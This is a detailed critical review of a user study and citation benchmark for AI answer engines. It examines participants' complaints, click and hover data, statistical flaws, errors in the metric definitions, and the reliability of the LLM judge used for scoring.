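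Another 17 complained about a lack of human input, mostly meaning that the engines guessed the context of a question instead of asking about it. One Bing Copilot user thought the sources were right but the context was lost, so the answer never got to the point. A Perplexity user wanted the engine to ask further questions to clear up any ambiguity. Users can correct a wrong guess with a follow-up question, but they may not notice the mistake when the engine fluently answers a slightly different question.

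One-sided answers are arguably a special case of this. An engine that treats "Why should zoos exist?" as a sign that the user likes zoos also assumes something it could have checked with the user.

Fourteen participants complained that the engines created extra work. They did not trust the answers and felt they had to check the sources, so the answer only added to their reading. A Perplexity user said that even five paragraphs with 300 sources would not help, because each source would need checking. In practice, participants opened only about one source per answer, so the complaint is best understood as a judgement about what it would take to trust an answer rather than a record of time lost.

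Finally, 12 participants thought that numbered citations were a poor fit for ordinary users. One, a program manager, did not understand the numbers because they play no part in that person's job or daily life. Another, a doctoral student, was thinking of people such as a mother or an aunt, who would not know what to make of them. Because the participants were largely academics, the count is better evidence of how they expected the public to cope with citations than of what anyone experienced.

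Venkit and colleagues report that Bing Copilot's users better understood where information came from because they could hover over a sentence to see its source. The evidence is weak. The only quotation in favour of hovering comes from P2, whom the participant table lists as a Perplexity user. P2 may have been talking about a similar feature in Perplexity, or the table may be wrong. Participants hovered over about two sources on average with each of the three engines, so Copilot's design did not visibly increase the number they looked at.

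The team's software scores none of the interface failures. Venkit and colleagues explain that the text of an answer and its sources isn't enough to measure them, and that doing so would probably take human testers or software that analyses images of the screen. An engine could therefore get a perfect score while giving its users no control.

### The two findings in the appendix

Twelve participants noticed that the engines assumed a Western setting, usually an American one. When a user asked whether a government should provide universal health care, You.com brought up the US government in its second sentence, though the user had not named a country. A Bing Copilot user said that answers about agriculture left out places such as India, where farming depends much more on local culture. If an engine doesn't say that it is assuming a Western setting, a reader in another country may think a statement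 about American insurance or farms applies everywhere.

The sessions aren't enough to tell how much of this was bias in the models. Venkit and colleagues acknowledge that the engines often use location data and that their recruitment centred on the United States. If most participants were there during the sessions, the engines may have detected their location and given American answers for that reason, which would not be unreasonable. Asking the same questions from Delhi or Nairobi would show whether location explains the answers.

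Engines also answered questions when they lacked the information to do so. Ten participants raised this, mostly about difficult expertise questions. A You.com user said the engine had picked out certain terms and then built sentences from random parts of a paper, none of which answered the question. The team invented an example of a question that an engine should refuse to answer because the theorem in it doesn't exist: "Does the theorem of Law dispersion explain relative accentuation?"

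Ten is the lowest count, but it may be the most misleading. Only people who asked a question with no answer could complain that an engine answered it anyway, and the papers don't report how many people asked one. If 11 did, the engines failed almost every time.

A flat refusal would not have satisfied these participants either. Researchers ask such questions because nobody has answered them. For the question about three elements, it would have been useful to say that no paper had combined them and then report what people had found about each one.

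## Recording whether people check the sources

Venkit and colleagues also counted how many sources participants hovered over with the mouse and how many they clicked on, because complaints about citations don't show whether anyone checks the sources.

### Hovers and clicks

These are the averages per query:

| | Sources listed | Sources cited | Sources hovered over | Sources clicked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
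| Perplexity | 5.00 | 2.58 | 2.12 | 1.29 |
| Bing Copilot | 4.46 | 2.80 | 2.10 | 0.76 |
| You.com | 3.57 | 3.57 | 2.00 | 1.07 |
| All three engines | 4.31 | 3.00 | about 2 | about 1 |
| Google | – | – | 11.81 | 3.80 |

Venkit and colleagues conclude that people using an answer engine tend to click on a single source and trust the engine's selection, while people using Google look more widely. Participants also opened no source for many queries, which is not apparent from the averages. On You.com the median was half a click, which means that they opened none for half of their queries.

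But the comparison with Google isn't fair. Google mostly offers links, so its users have to open some pages to learn much. Users of an answer engine have already read an answer, so they click only to check it or to find out more.

The number of clicks is better compared with the number of sources the engines cited. Participants opened about one in three cited sources, which is fairly diligent but still leaves a lot unchecked, because the other two usually support different statements.

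Hovers are even harder to compare, because someone reading down a page of Google results may move the mouse across a dozen links without considering any of them, whereas hovering over a sentence in Bing Copilot brings up its source. The team presumably counted hovers from the recordings of the video calls. Anyone repeating the audit now could automate this with a browser extension like the one described in *SearchLog* (He, Xia and colleagues, 2026), which is designed for laboratory studies and logs clicks, hovered text, scrolling, tab switching and any AI summaries on the page.

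Participants may also have used some of their clicks in Google to check what they had just read in the answer engine. The audit would count those clicks as ordinary Google use.

### Questions that matched the participant's opinion

Comparing the debate questions with each other avoids the problem with Google, because participants used an answer engine for all of them. On average, they hovered over 1.08 sources and clicked on 0.48 when the question favoured their own opinion, compared with 2.95 and 1.72 when it favoured the opposite opinion.

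The text of both the preprint and the FAccT paper swaps the last two figures, giving 1.72 hovers and 2.95 clicks. The table in each paper must be right, since people have to hover over a link before they can click it.

This is probably the most important result in the interaction data. The engines mostly argued for whichever side the question favoured, so participants checked the sources least when an answer told them what they already believed. Readers are also least likely to notice when such answers leave out the other side's arguments.

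Some of the difference may come from curiosity rather than suspicion. A supporter of zoos, for example, might open sources because they have never read the case against zoos. Participants were thinking aloud, so the transcripts could help to separate the two motives, but Venkit and colleagues report no such analysis.

### 82 queries from 21 people

Venkit and colleagues tested these differences with t-tests. A t-test gives a p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. The p-value for the difference in hovers between Google and the answer engines was about 8 × 10⁻⁵³.

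A sample of 21 people seems too small to justify a figure that small. If the type of engine made no difference, each person would be equally likely to hover more on either one, and the chance that all 21 would hover more on the same one would be about one in a million. That is still some 46 orders of magnitude larger than the published figure.

The extra certainty comes from counting queries as if they were people. The papers don't state how many queries went into the tests, but the averages and test statistics fit a total of 82, with 24 on Perplexity, 30 on Bing Copilot and 28 on You.com. Each participant therefore contributed about four. (This is far fewer than the 303 questions in the benchmark, so the team apparently counted clicks for only some of them.)

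An independent t-test assumes that each observation tells us something new. But someone who opens every source on the first question will probably do so on the second, so the second query adds less information than a query from a new person would. Statisticians often approximate the loss with this formula:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of queries, m is the number per person, and ρ is the share of the variation due to differences between people. If ρ were 0.5, the 82 queries would estimate an average about as precisely as 33 independent queries. If ρ were 1, they would be equivalent to about 21, one for each participant.

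People differ greatly in how often they click on search results. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, modelled 91,121 visits to Google results pages by 647 people, with a separate baseline for each person. Someone one standard deviation above the average had about five times the average person's odds of clicking on a result. By comparison, an AI summary halved the odds for a short, simple query. In a small sample, a few habitual clickers could easily create or hide an effect of that size.

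The audit's tests have a second flaw, which may have the opposite effect. Each person ran the same query on both an answer engine and Google, but an independent t-test ignores this pairing. A paired test removes each person's general tendency to click and depends on how much the difference between the two engines varies from person to person. The correct p-value could therefore be larger or smaller than a simple correction for repeated queries would give, though 10⁻⁵³ is still not credible.

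The simplest fix would be to average each participant's clicks per query on each type of engine and compare the 21 pairs of averages. A mixed-effects model would be better, since it gives each person their own baseline and can do the same for each question. The model should also treat clicks as counts, because a t-test is a poor fit for data with so many zeros.

The Google result would certainly hold. Participants hovered over at least six sources for every Google query and at most six for every answer-engine query, so the two sets of counts can overlap only at six.

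The effect of opinion is less certain. The figures are consistent with about 25 matching and 22 opposing queries, or roughly one of each per person. Repeated queries from the same person inflate the sample less here, but the result depends on few observations and on which topics people got. The difference is large enough that it would probably hold up, but its exact size is unreliable.

### Clicks in everyday searches

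The audit's participants had a researcher watching them. Other studies have recorded what people do when they search for their own reasons.

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025, covering 68,879 different Google searches. About 18% of the searches produced an AI Overview, Google's AI-written summary. People clicked on a source cited in the summary in 1% of visits to those pages. They clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits, compared with 15% when there was no summary. They ended their browsing session in 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% for pages without one.

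The 1% may be slightly too low, because Pew checked only the first three sources in each summary. Pew also repeated the searches in April to see which ones produced summaries, and Google may have shown something different in March. Many searches also need no checking. But even if the true figure were several times higher, people would rarely open the cited pages.

Pew's comparison of pages with and without summaries doesn't show that the summaries caused the drop in clicks. Summaries appear more often for long searches and for questions, which may need fewer clicks anyway. Chapekis and colleagues, also at Pew, found that the drop remained after they accounted for the length and form of the search, but other differences between the searches could still contribute to it.

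An experiment has since settled most of this. For *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recruited 1,065 people in the United States to install a browser extension for two weeks in January and February 2026. For a random group of them, the extension silently removed AI Overviews and moved the other results up. On searches that triggered an Overview, people who could see it made 0.38 clicks to outside websites per search, compared with 0.61 for people who could not. On searches that triggered none, the two groups behaved almost identically, as expected. Unlike the audit, Agarwal and Sen accounted for repeated searches by the same person when they calculated their margins of error.

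A third group had to use AI Mode, Google's conversational search, which is closer to the answer engines in the audit. They made 0.36 clicks per search, compared with 0.52 for people using ordinary Google with Overviews. Many in the AI Mode group dropped out or found ways around the extension, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Most of these missing clicks are visits people would have made to find information, so they matter more to publishers than to anyone worried about whether people check sources. Clicks on the citations themselves are better evidence of checking. In a later summary of the experiment, Agarwal and Sen reported that these made up about 8% of all clicks.

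People are more willing to follow citations in some settings. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 37,561 readers of The Washington Post in October and November 2024, soon after the audit. Some readers saw an AI answer above the usual search results, with citations to up to five of the newspaper's articles. Compared with the searches of readers who saw only the results, their searches led to a click on an ordinary result less often, by 21 percentage points, but to a click on a cited article more often, by 14 points. They also searched more often, so they opened 6% more articles per person.

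That is much higher than Pew's 1%. The Post's readers had come to the site to read news, and every citation led to another article there, so they probably clicked to keep reading. The extra clicks are not good evidence that readers were checking the answers.

### Trust in answers with citations

Citations could make people trust an answer more even if few of them open the sources. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* with 303 people, who each asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in the answers from 1 to 10. The answers came with zero, one or five citations, depending on the group. Some people got relevant links, and others got random links taken from earlier participants' questions.

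Ding and colleagues report that people trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, even when the links were random. Random links raised trust less than relevant ones, and five citations raised it no more than one. Similarly, a Perplexity user in the audit admitted to seeing a source and assuming it was valid.

Ding and colleagues counted even hovering over a citation as a check, yet participants checked only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations, about 10%. The two hovers per answer in the audit are therefore probably closer to an upper limit than to what ordinary users do. One participant predicted that they would stop checking sources with regular use.

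Ding and colleagues also found that people who checked an answer trusted it less. The experiment can't show whether the checking or the distrust came first, because doubtful people may check more, and checking a random link may create doubt.

The trust result has the same statistical problem as the audit. The main test treats about 3,040 ratings as independent, although each person gave ten and saw the same number of citations every time. The effect is plausible, but treating the ratings this way makes the evidence for it look stronger than it is. If differences between people accounted for 30% of the variation in ratings, the test statistic would fall from 10.2 to about 2.8, just short of the usual threshold for significance.

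### Speed and accuracy

When answers are usually right and a mistake would do little harm, opening three sources to check one is a waste of time. One participant reasonably complained that checking adds work.

The clearest evidence of a benefit comes from *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023), in which 90 people chose between pairs of cars on the basis of cargo space and length, using either a conventional search engine or a tool built on GPT-3.5. On average, people took 1.6 minutes per choice with the AI tool and 3.4 minutes with conventional search. Their accuracy on the four routine choices was similar, at about 95% and 92%.

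The fifth choice involved a car whose cargo space the model tended to get wrong. Of the people using the AI tool, 47% chose correctly, compared with 93% of those using conventional search. Nobody who was given the wrong measurement searched again, even though it was oddly small for such a large car. Afterwards, the two groups rated their tools as equally reliable.

GPT-3.5 is obsolete and the tool gave no citations, so these error rates don't apply to the answer engines of 2026. But people may well still behave the same way, because as mistakes become rarer, they have less reason to check, and the remaining mistakes become easier to miss.

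Other evidence on speed is mixed. In *Rethinking Search*, a 2025 study of university students, participants finished a set of academic problems in about 19 minutes with a chatbot and 24 with Google. Those who used both took 30 minutes but were the most accurate. Lee and colleagues found that the Post's readers took in 62% more information per minute with AI answers, but the researchers counted every answer on the screen as information consumed, whether or not anyone read it. When Agarwal and Sen removed AI Overviews, people said they were just as satisfied with Google and found information just as easily.

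People check more when they have a specific reason to. In a second experiment with 120 people, Spatharioti and colleagues highlighted the model's low-confidence measurements in red. On the difficult choice, accuracy rose from 26% to between 53% and 58%, mostly because people searched again. More general encouragement seems to have less effect. *MetaCues* (2026) tested a tool that prompts people to engage critically with AI answers, and its 146 participants did not click on significantly more sources.

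## Turning an answer into eight scores

Few people check an answer against all of its sources, so the benchmark uses a series of scripts and an LLM judge to compare every statement in an answer with every listed source. It does this for each of the 303 questions and calculates eight scores from the results.

### Capturing and labelling the answer

The software needs four things from each engine: the question, the text of the answer, the citations in the text and the web addresses of the sources. The engines' programming interfaces did not supply all four, so Venkit and colleagues wrote scripts that operated each website through a browser and copied what appeared on the page.

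This tests what users see. But each script depends on the site's layout, so every new engine needs its own script and a redesign can break an old one. Bing Copilot and You.com have changed so much since 2024 that their scripts have probably stopped working.

The next step uses an LLM judge, which was GPT-4o in 2024 and is GPT-5 by default in DeepTRACE. In some cases its labels agree only moderately well with those of human raters, but the definitions would matter even if the judge were perfect.

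The judge first splits the answer into statements. Venkit and colleagues say a statement is usually a sentence and occasionally part of one, but their printed instructions are to copy out the sentences unchanged. Nearly all statements are therefore probably whole sentences.

The judge also marks each statement as relevant or filler. This test is easy to pass because anything related to the answer counts as relevant, and only introductions, conclusions and similar padding fail. The judge's instructions describe sentences with a citation as "almost always core statements", which may give a small advantage to engines that cite a lot.

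For debate questions, the judge sorts the statements into pro, con and neutral. A pro statement agrees with the side the question favours. If the question is "Why should zoos not exist?", an argument against zoos is a pro statement.

Finally, the judge rates the confidence of the whole answer from 1 to 5. Venkit and colleagues say the instructions include example phrases for different levels of confidence, but the printed version only describes the five levels. It also mixes up confidence with clarity, since the top level is for language that is "very clear and confident". The scale has no obvious place for an answer that expresses doubt very clearly, such as one stating that nobody knows whether a treatment works. A judge that follows these descriptions might rate an engine as confident partly because it writes clearly.

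### Comparing statements with sources

The team next downloaded the listed pages using Reader, a Jina AI tool that extracts the text of a web page. They inspected about 100 of the results. Some contained stray menu items and advertisements, but the quality was good enough.

Leaving out the roughly 15% of sources that Reader could not open may put some engines at a disadvantage. If the only page that supports a statement is behind a paywall, the statement presumably counts as unsupported. An engine that relies on journal articles could therefore score worse than one that relies on free blogs. Venkit and colleagues point out that users probably couldn't open those pages either. That argument is reasonable for the general public, but less so for academics who have access through a university library.

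The software then builds two tables, each with a row for each statement and a column for each source. The citation matrix has a 1 wherever the statement cites the source and a 0 elsewhere, which a script can work out from the citation numbers. The support matrix has a 1 wherever the source supports the statement. To fill it in, the judge reads the text of one source and one statement at a time, without the question or the rest of the answer, so a sentence that begins "It also reduces" may be hard to judge.

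Venkit and colleagues report about 80,000 of these comparisons, far too many to pay people to make. The DeepTRACE paper gives the same figure, which can't be right if the judge checked every pair. Venkit and colleagues found that reports from GPT-5 Deep Research averaged about 142 statements and 18 sources, which makes about 2,600 pairs per report and nearly 800,000 for the 303 reports from this one system. The team most likely copied the figure from the earlier paper, which would be harmless. If it made only 80,000 comparisons, some statements may count as unsupported only because the judge never saw the right page.

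The judge's instructions also allow three verdicts (full, partial or no support), but the support matrix has only two values, and the papers don't explain how "partial" verdicts are recorded. That choice could change the scores a good deal, since long sentences often contain one claim that is in the source and another that isn't.

Checking one source at a time causes a different problem when a sentence combines facts from two pages. If an engine writes that one zoo charges $20 and another charges $30, and cites each zoo's price list, neither page fully supports the sentence. On a strict reading, the sentence is unsupported and both citations are wrong, even though the two pages together support it. Deep research agents are largely meant to combine sources, so this could affect them more than simpler engines.

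The matrix also gives a source a 0 whether it contradicts a claim or just doesn't mention it, even though citing a page for the opposite of what it says is a much worse mistake.

### A worked example

Here is an invented answer to "Why should zoos exist?" The engine lists four sources, A to D, and the table combines the two matrices.

| Statement | Label | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
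| 1. Zoos breed endangered species. | Relevant, pro | Cited, supports | Supports | – | – |
| 2. Visits to zoos teach children about wildlife. | Relevant, pro | Supports | Cited | – | – |
| 3. Zoos pay for most conservation work in the wild. | Relevant, pro | Cited | – | – | – |
| 4. Some large animals do badly in captivity. | Relevant, con | – | Supports | Cited, supports | – |
| 5. Many countries license their zoos. | Relevant, neutral | – | – | Supports | – |
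| 6. Thanks for asking! | Filler | – | – | – | – |

Statement 2 is a misattribution because it cites B when the support is in A. Statement 3 has a citation, but none of the sources support it. Statement 5 is supported but has no citation. The answer never uses source D. Suppose the judge also gives the answer the maximum confidence rating of 5.

These are the eight measures, with two definitions corrected for reasons explained below:

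| Measure | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided answer | 0 if the answer has both pro and con statements, otherwise 1 | 0 |
| Overconfident answer | 1 if the answer is one-sided and has a confidence rating of 5, otherwise 0 | 0 |
| Relevant statements | relevant statements ÷ all statements | 5/6 |
| Uncited sources | listed sources that the answer never cites ÷ listed sources | 1/4 |
| Unsupported statements | relevant statements that no listed source supports ÷ relevant statements | 1/5 |
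| Source necessity | fewest sources that together support every supported statement ÷ listed sources | 2/4 |
| Citation accuracy | citations to a source that supports the statement ÷ all citations | 2/4 |
| Citation thoroughness | citations to a source that supports the statement ÷ all pairs in which a source supports a statement | 2/6 |

A high score is good for relevant statements, source necessity and the two citation measures, and bad for the other four.

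### The answer text

The example passes the test for one-sidedness because statement 4 is a con. One con statement is enough, so a page of arguments for zoos would pass if it included a single line about animals suffering in captivity. If a balanced answer needs more than this, the published rates of one-sidedness are too low.

The formula can also wrongly count an answer as one-sided when it contains only neutral statements or is a refusal, because neither has both pro and con statements. This is probably rare with questions that ask for reasons. Reporting the number of statements on each side, which in the example is three against one, would still be more informative.

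If the engine had left out statement 4, the answer would have been both one-sided and overconfident. The measure of overconfidence never applies to a balanced answer, so an engine can improve its score by adding a counterargument without changing its tone. Venkit and colleagues combined the two measures because it is hard to decide how confident an answer to any given question should be. It is hard, and it is reasonable to count confident answers that omit the other side of a contested question. But the 16 participants who complained about overconfident language didn't mean only such answers, and the measure excludes expertise questions.

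The measure of relevant statements catches remarks like "Thanks for asking!" and little else. The team links it to the complaint about simplistic writing, but a childish or empty sentence such as "Zoos are important for many reasons" would probably count as relevant because it relates to the answer.

In DeepTRACE, the shares of relevant and unsupported statements have different denominators, so they need not add up to 100%. In the example they are 83% and 20%. But in the results that Venkit and colleagues published in 2026, they strangely add up to exactly 100% for three of the seven systems in the deep research table. GPT-5 Deep Research has 87.5% and 12.5%, GPT-5's ordinary web search has 41.1% and 58.9%, and a You.com agent called ARI has 37.15% and 62.85%.

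This is very unlikely to be a coincidence. The team may have calculated relevance for these systems as the share of statements with support. If so, those three figures don't measure relevance and aren't comparable with the figures for the other systems.

### Two faults in the printed definitions

The printed formula for uncited sources is the number of *cited* sources divided by the number of listed sources. In the example this gives 3/4, although only one of the four sources is uncited. An engine that cited every source it listed would get 100%, the worst possible score.

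The mistake seems to be only in the write-up. In the papers' example, an answer that cites all five of its sources gets 0/5, which is the uncited share, and the published results also use the uncited share. But anyone who wrote new software from the formula would rank the engines in reverse order.

The fault in source necessity is more serious because it may have affected the results. The measure is supposed to show how many of the listed sources an answer needs, so that an engine gets no credit for padding its list with duplicates. Venkit and colleagues calculate it as a minimum vertex cover, a term from graph theory.

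In a graph of the answer, each statement and each source is a dot, and a line joins each statement to every source that supports it. A vertex cover is a set of dots that touches every line, and a minimum vertex cover is the smallest such set. The example has six lines: 1–A, 1–B, 2–A, 4–B, 4–C and 5–C. The dots A, B and C touch all six, and no two dots do, so source necessity would be 3/4.

But a reader doesn't need B. Source A supports statements 1 and 2, and source C supports statements 4 and 5, so these two sources cover every supported statement. The correct score is 2/4. A vertex cover has to touch every line, including 1–B and 4–B, while a reader needs only one line from each supported statement. Finding the fewest sources that cover every supported statement is called the minimum set cover problem.

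Duplicates show why the difference matters. If two copies of the same article both support the same two statements, there are four lines, and it takes two dots to touch them all. Those dots can be the two copies, in which case both count as necessary, or the two statements, in which case neither copy does. Neither result makes sense, since one copy is enough. The measure fails in the situation that 12 participants complained about. Allowing only source dots is no better, because every source that supports any statement then counts as necessary.

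If the software counts all the dots in the cover, any error favours the engine, because the count can't be lower than the number of sources in the smallest sufficient set. Each source in that set must support at least one statement that the others don't, or the set could do without it. If we pick one such statement for each source, the lines joining the pairs have no dots in common, so a vertex cover needs a separate dot for each line.

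The team may have meant a set cover when they wrote "vertex cover". In the papers' illustration, which has seven statements and five sources, Venkit and colleagues report that sources 1, 2 and 3 form a minimum vertex cover, for a score of 3/5. But those sources leave three lines untouched, because source 4 supports the first statement and source 5 supports the second and the fifth. The alternative they give is sources 2, 3 and 4, which suggests that sources 1 and 4 are interchangeable because both support the first statement, as in a set cover.

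However, they name the Hopcroft–Karp algorithm as their method. It finds the largest set of lines that share no dots. You can derive a minimum vertex cover from that set but not, in general, a minimum set cover. If the software works this way, the published scores for source necessity are probably too high.

The code is public, but the front page of the repository, Salesforce AI Research's *Answer Engine (RAG) Evaluation*, doesn't define the measures. The easiest way to find out is to run the scoring function on a small case like the zoo answer and see whether it returns 2/4 or 3/4. Correcting the function would not be difficult. Minimum set cover is hard to compute in general, but an answer with four sources has only 16 possible combinations, and standard optimization software should handle the longer lists of most deep research agents.

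Both faults remain in the version of DeepTRACE that Venkit and colleagues published at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, a major machine learning conference. Apparently, either no reviewer tried the formulas on an example or nobody acted on the result.

### Accuracy and thoroughness of citations

Citation accuracy and citation thoroughness have the same numerator, the number of cells with a 1 in both matrices. In the example, these cells are 1–A and 4–C. Citation accuracy divides this number by the total number of 1s in the citation matrix, and citation thoroughness divides it by the total in the support matrix. Search researchers call these measures precision and recall.

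An engine could easily score well on one measure and badly on the other, so readers should always consider the two together. If its only citation were source A for statement 1, its accuracy would be 100%, but its thoroughness would drop to 1/6. If it cited all four sources after each of the five relevant statements, its thoroughness would be 100%, but only 6 of its 20 citations would be accurate.

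The scores in this example also depend on whether partial support counts. Suppose source B says that school groups visit zoos but not that the children learn anything. The judge might decide that B partially supports statement 2. Accuracy would then rise from 2/4 to 3/4 and thoroughness from 2/6 to 3/7 if partial support counts, and both would stay the same if it doesn't.

Thoroughness is the less useful of the two because it treats all missing citations alike. The zoo answer is missing four. Citing A for statement 2 and C for statement 5 would give readers a correct source where they now have none. Citing B for statements 1 and 4 would only add a second source to statements that already have a good one. If D were a copy of A, it would support statements 1 and 2 as well, and thoroughness would fall from 2/6 to 2/8, even though the answer and its citations would be the same. An engine that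 lists duplicates should already get a low score for source necessity, if that score is calculated correctly, and it then gets a low score for thoroughness if it doesn't cite them all.

A reader checking an answer would probably care most about how many of its statements have at least one citation that supports them. In the example, two of the five relevant statements do. None of the eight measures gives this number, although anyone with the two matrices could calculate it in a line or two of code.

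For all the measures that are fractions, the papers don't state whether the team scored each answer and averaged the scores, or added up the counts from all the answers before dividing. Suppose one answer has a single citation, which is accurate, and another has nine, of which one is accurate. The average of the two scores is 56%, but only 2 of the 10 citations, or 20%, are accurate. The papers also don't explain how the team handled citation accuracy for answers with no citations, where the formula would divide by zero. These choices could matter more for deep research agents, whose reports vary more in length.

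### Complaints without a measure

Venkit and colleagues attached a measure to their design recommendations where they could, which covered nine of the 16 and left seven without one. Two of the nine share the same measure, source necessity.

The seven include all four recommendations about the interface: letting users give feedback on the sources, making citations interactive, placing citations closer to the words they support, and declining to answer when the information isn't there. Measuring the first two requires a person or software that can look at the screen. But the team could have measured the last one from the text of the answers. They had already thought of a question about a theorem that doesn't exist, and 50 more like it would have shown how often each engine made something up.

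Two others are to distinguish sourced information from what the model adds, and to make clear what type each source is.

The remaining recommendation without a measure is to reflect on how thorough an answer is, which the team links to the universal complaint about missing detail. One way to measure thoroughness is to count how many of a question's sub-questions an answer covers, as Kaige Xie, Laban and others do in a companion paper that Salesforce AI Research lists in the same repository. A question about a treatment, for example, might have sub-questions about the size of the effect, the side effects and the cost. An answer that only said the treatment "improves recovery" would score badly.

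Some of the nine recommendations with a measure aren't really covered either. The team uses citation thoroughness for the recommendation to favour expert sources, but thoroughness doesn't measure expertise. A LinkedIn post can support a statement as well as a journal article can, and an engine that cited every blog supporting its statements would get full marks. It would be fairer to say that eight of the 16 recommendations have no measure. Thoroughness would suit the recommendation to cite all relevant sources for a claim, but the team uses source necessity for that one, which rewards having few sources.

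The complaint about missing citations, which 18 participants raised, has a similar problem. It is measured by unsupported statements, a score that doesn't depend on citations. Statement 5 in the example has no citation, which is what these participants objected to, but it passes because source C supports it. Only the thoroughness score reflects the missing citation, and it doesn't distinguish a statement with no citation from one that lacks a citation to a second source.

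### Support and truth

None of the eight measures tests whether a statement is true. Venkit and colleagues say they focused on the answer's format, sources and citations because these were the main themes of the user study. They also leave the completeness of answers to future work.

An unsupported statement may well be true. Perhaps zoos do pay for most conservation work in the wild, and the engine failed to find a page that says so. The model may have learned it in training, or the page may have been among the 15% that Reader couldn't open. The 2024 preprint describes its results as evidence of "frequent hallucination", which in ordinary use means that the engines made things up. The rate of unsupported statements measures how much of an answer a reader could not confirm from the listed sources, which is a real problem, but it doesn't measure how much of the answer is false.

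Supported statements can also be false, like Google's advice to put glue on pizza. If an engine replaces a wrong figure in its source with the correct one, it loses marks twice, because the statement has no support and its citation is inaccurate. It would have lost no marks for copying the mistake.

Checking the quality of the sources would help. *SourceBench* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) scores the web pages that AI systems cite in reply to 100 real-world queries, including factual questions, arguments and shopping. Its eight measures include each page's factual accuracy, objectivity, freshness and authority. It also uses an LLM judge, calibrated against human labels. If a page is accurate and supports a statement, the statement is probably true, so the two benchmarks would work well together. An auditor would still have to deal with true statements that no listed page supports.

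The audit could have taken a more direct approach by asking the participants what a correct answer to their own technical questions must contain. A list of three or four essential points for each of the 135 expertise questions would have let the software check for both correctness and missing detail, even though some questions have no single right answer. Experts would disagree, for example, about the most relevant models in computational hydrology.

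## Checking the AI model that does the scoring

Seven of the eight scores depend on labels from the LLM judge, while the share of uncited sources comes directly from the citation numbers. Those seven scores can be no more reliable than the judge, and the team compared the judge with people on only two of its tasks.

### Two checks on 100 items each

Two annotators rated the confidence of 100 answers, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.72 with the judge's. Two annotators also decided whether the source supported the statement in 100 statement-source pairs, and here the correlation was 0.62. Venkit and colleagues describe this as moderate agreement and acknowledge that relying on a language model limits the benchmark. They had little choice, though, because at the $25 an hour they paid annotators, the roughly 80,000 support judgments would have cost about $167,000 if each took five minutes.

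With only 100 pairs, the true correlation for support could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.48 to 0.73. The papers also don't report how the team chose the pairs, how often the two annotators agreed, or whether the annotators had already seen the judge's verdicts.

A correlation also misses some kinds of error. If the judge rated every answer one point higher than people did, the correlation would be a perfect 1. But only answers rated 5 can count as overconfident, so the judge would wrongly count every one-sided answer that people rated 4.

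The papers report no check of how well the judge separates relevant statements from filler, or pro statements from con. Errors between pro and con are the bigger worry, because a single con statement makes an answer count as balanced. If the judge had a 2% chance of mislabelling each pro statement as a con, an answer with 19 statements, all pro, would be scored as balanced about a third of the time. That length is about the average for Perplexity. At 142 statements, the average for GPT-5 Deep Research, the figure would be 94%, so the longest reports would tend to look the most balanced.

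### What a correlation of 0.62 means

If yes and no are equally common in the support matrix, a correlation of 0.62 means the judge and the annotators agree about 81% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. (In that case, the correlation is twice the agreement rate minus one.)

The judge is wrong about 19% of pairs, but its error rate on unsupported statements can be much higher, because the benchmark compares each statement with every source and counts it as supported if the judge accepts any one of them. Suppose an engine lists four sources and the judge makes both kinds of mistake equally often and independently. If a statement has no support, the judge must reject all four sources to score it correctly. The chance of that is 0.81⁴, or 43%, so the statement wrongly passes 57% of the time. A statement with one supporting source wrongly fails only if the judge rejects that source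 and the other three. The chance of that is 0.19 × 0.81³, or about 10%.

On these assumptions, the benchmark would be much too kind to the engines. But very different judges can have the same correlation. All three of these would score 0.62 against annotators who found support in half of the pairs:

| Judge | Says yes to an unsupported pair | Says no to a supported pair | Wrongly passes a statement with no support | Wrongly fails a statement with one supporting source |
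|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed | 19% | 19% | 57% | 10% |
| Lenient | 44% | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| Strict | 0% | 44% | 0% | 44% |

The papers don't report which kind of error is more common, so the published rates of unsupported statements could be too high or too low. Four numbers would have helped a lot: how often both answers were yes, how often both were no, and how often they differed in each direction.

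Citation accuracy depends on single pairs, so the judge's errors don't build up in the same way, but they still pull scores towards the middle. With the even-handed judge, an engine with perfect citations would score about 81%, below the 90% the team requires for an "acceptable" grade. An engine whose citations were all wrong would score 19%.

The errors are surely not independent. A judge is more likely to wrongly accept a page on the right topic than an unrelated one, and a judge that misreads a statement may repeat the mistake with every source. The even-handed model doesn't fit the deep research results. You.com's agent listed about 57 sources per report, so with a 19% chance of a false yes per source, virtually every statement would have passed. Yet Venkit and colleagues report that 75% had no support. If the errors were independent and the reports had similar numbers of sources, the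 judge can't have given a false yes to more than about 0.5% of the statement-source pairs. Perhaps the judge was much stricter with these reports, or its mistakes were concentrated on a few statements, or it never compared most of the pairs.

Even the 81% assumes that the team calculated the correlation from yes/no labels. If the team used the judge's three verdicts instead, the correlation can't be converted into an agreement rate this way.

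### Pages that would not load

The software couldn't fetch 15% of source pages, which inflates the share of statements counted as unsupported, however accurate the judge is. Suppose that 80% of an engine's statements have support, each from a single page. If 15% of those pages don't load, the benchmark will report 32% of statements as unsupported instead of 20%. If each supported statement had two supporting pages, the figure would be only about 22%. The missing pages therefore do the most harm to engines that list no redundant sources, the very practice that the source necessity metric is meant to reward.

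It would be better for an answer engine audit to report separately how many statements cite a page that it couldn't read. Readers would then know how far the unsupported rate might fall if those pages contained the evidence. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026), a benchmark of judges for deep research citations, similarly treats whether a link opens as a separate criterion, which a script can check without a judge.

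### An old check for a new judge

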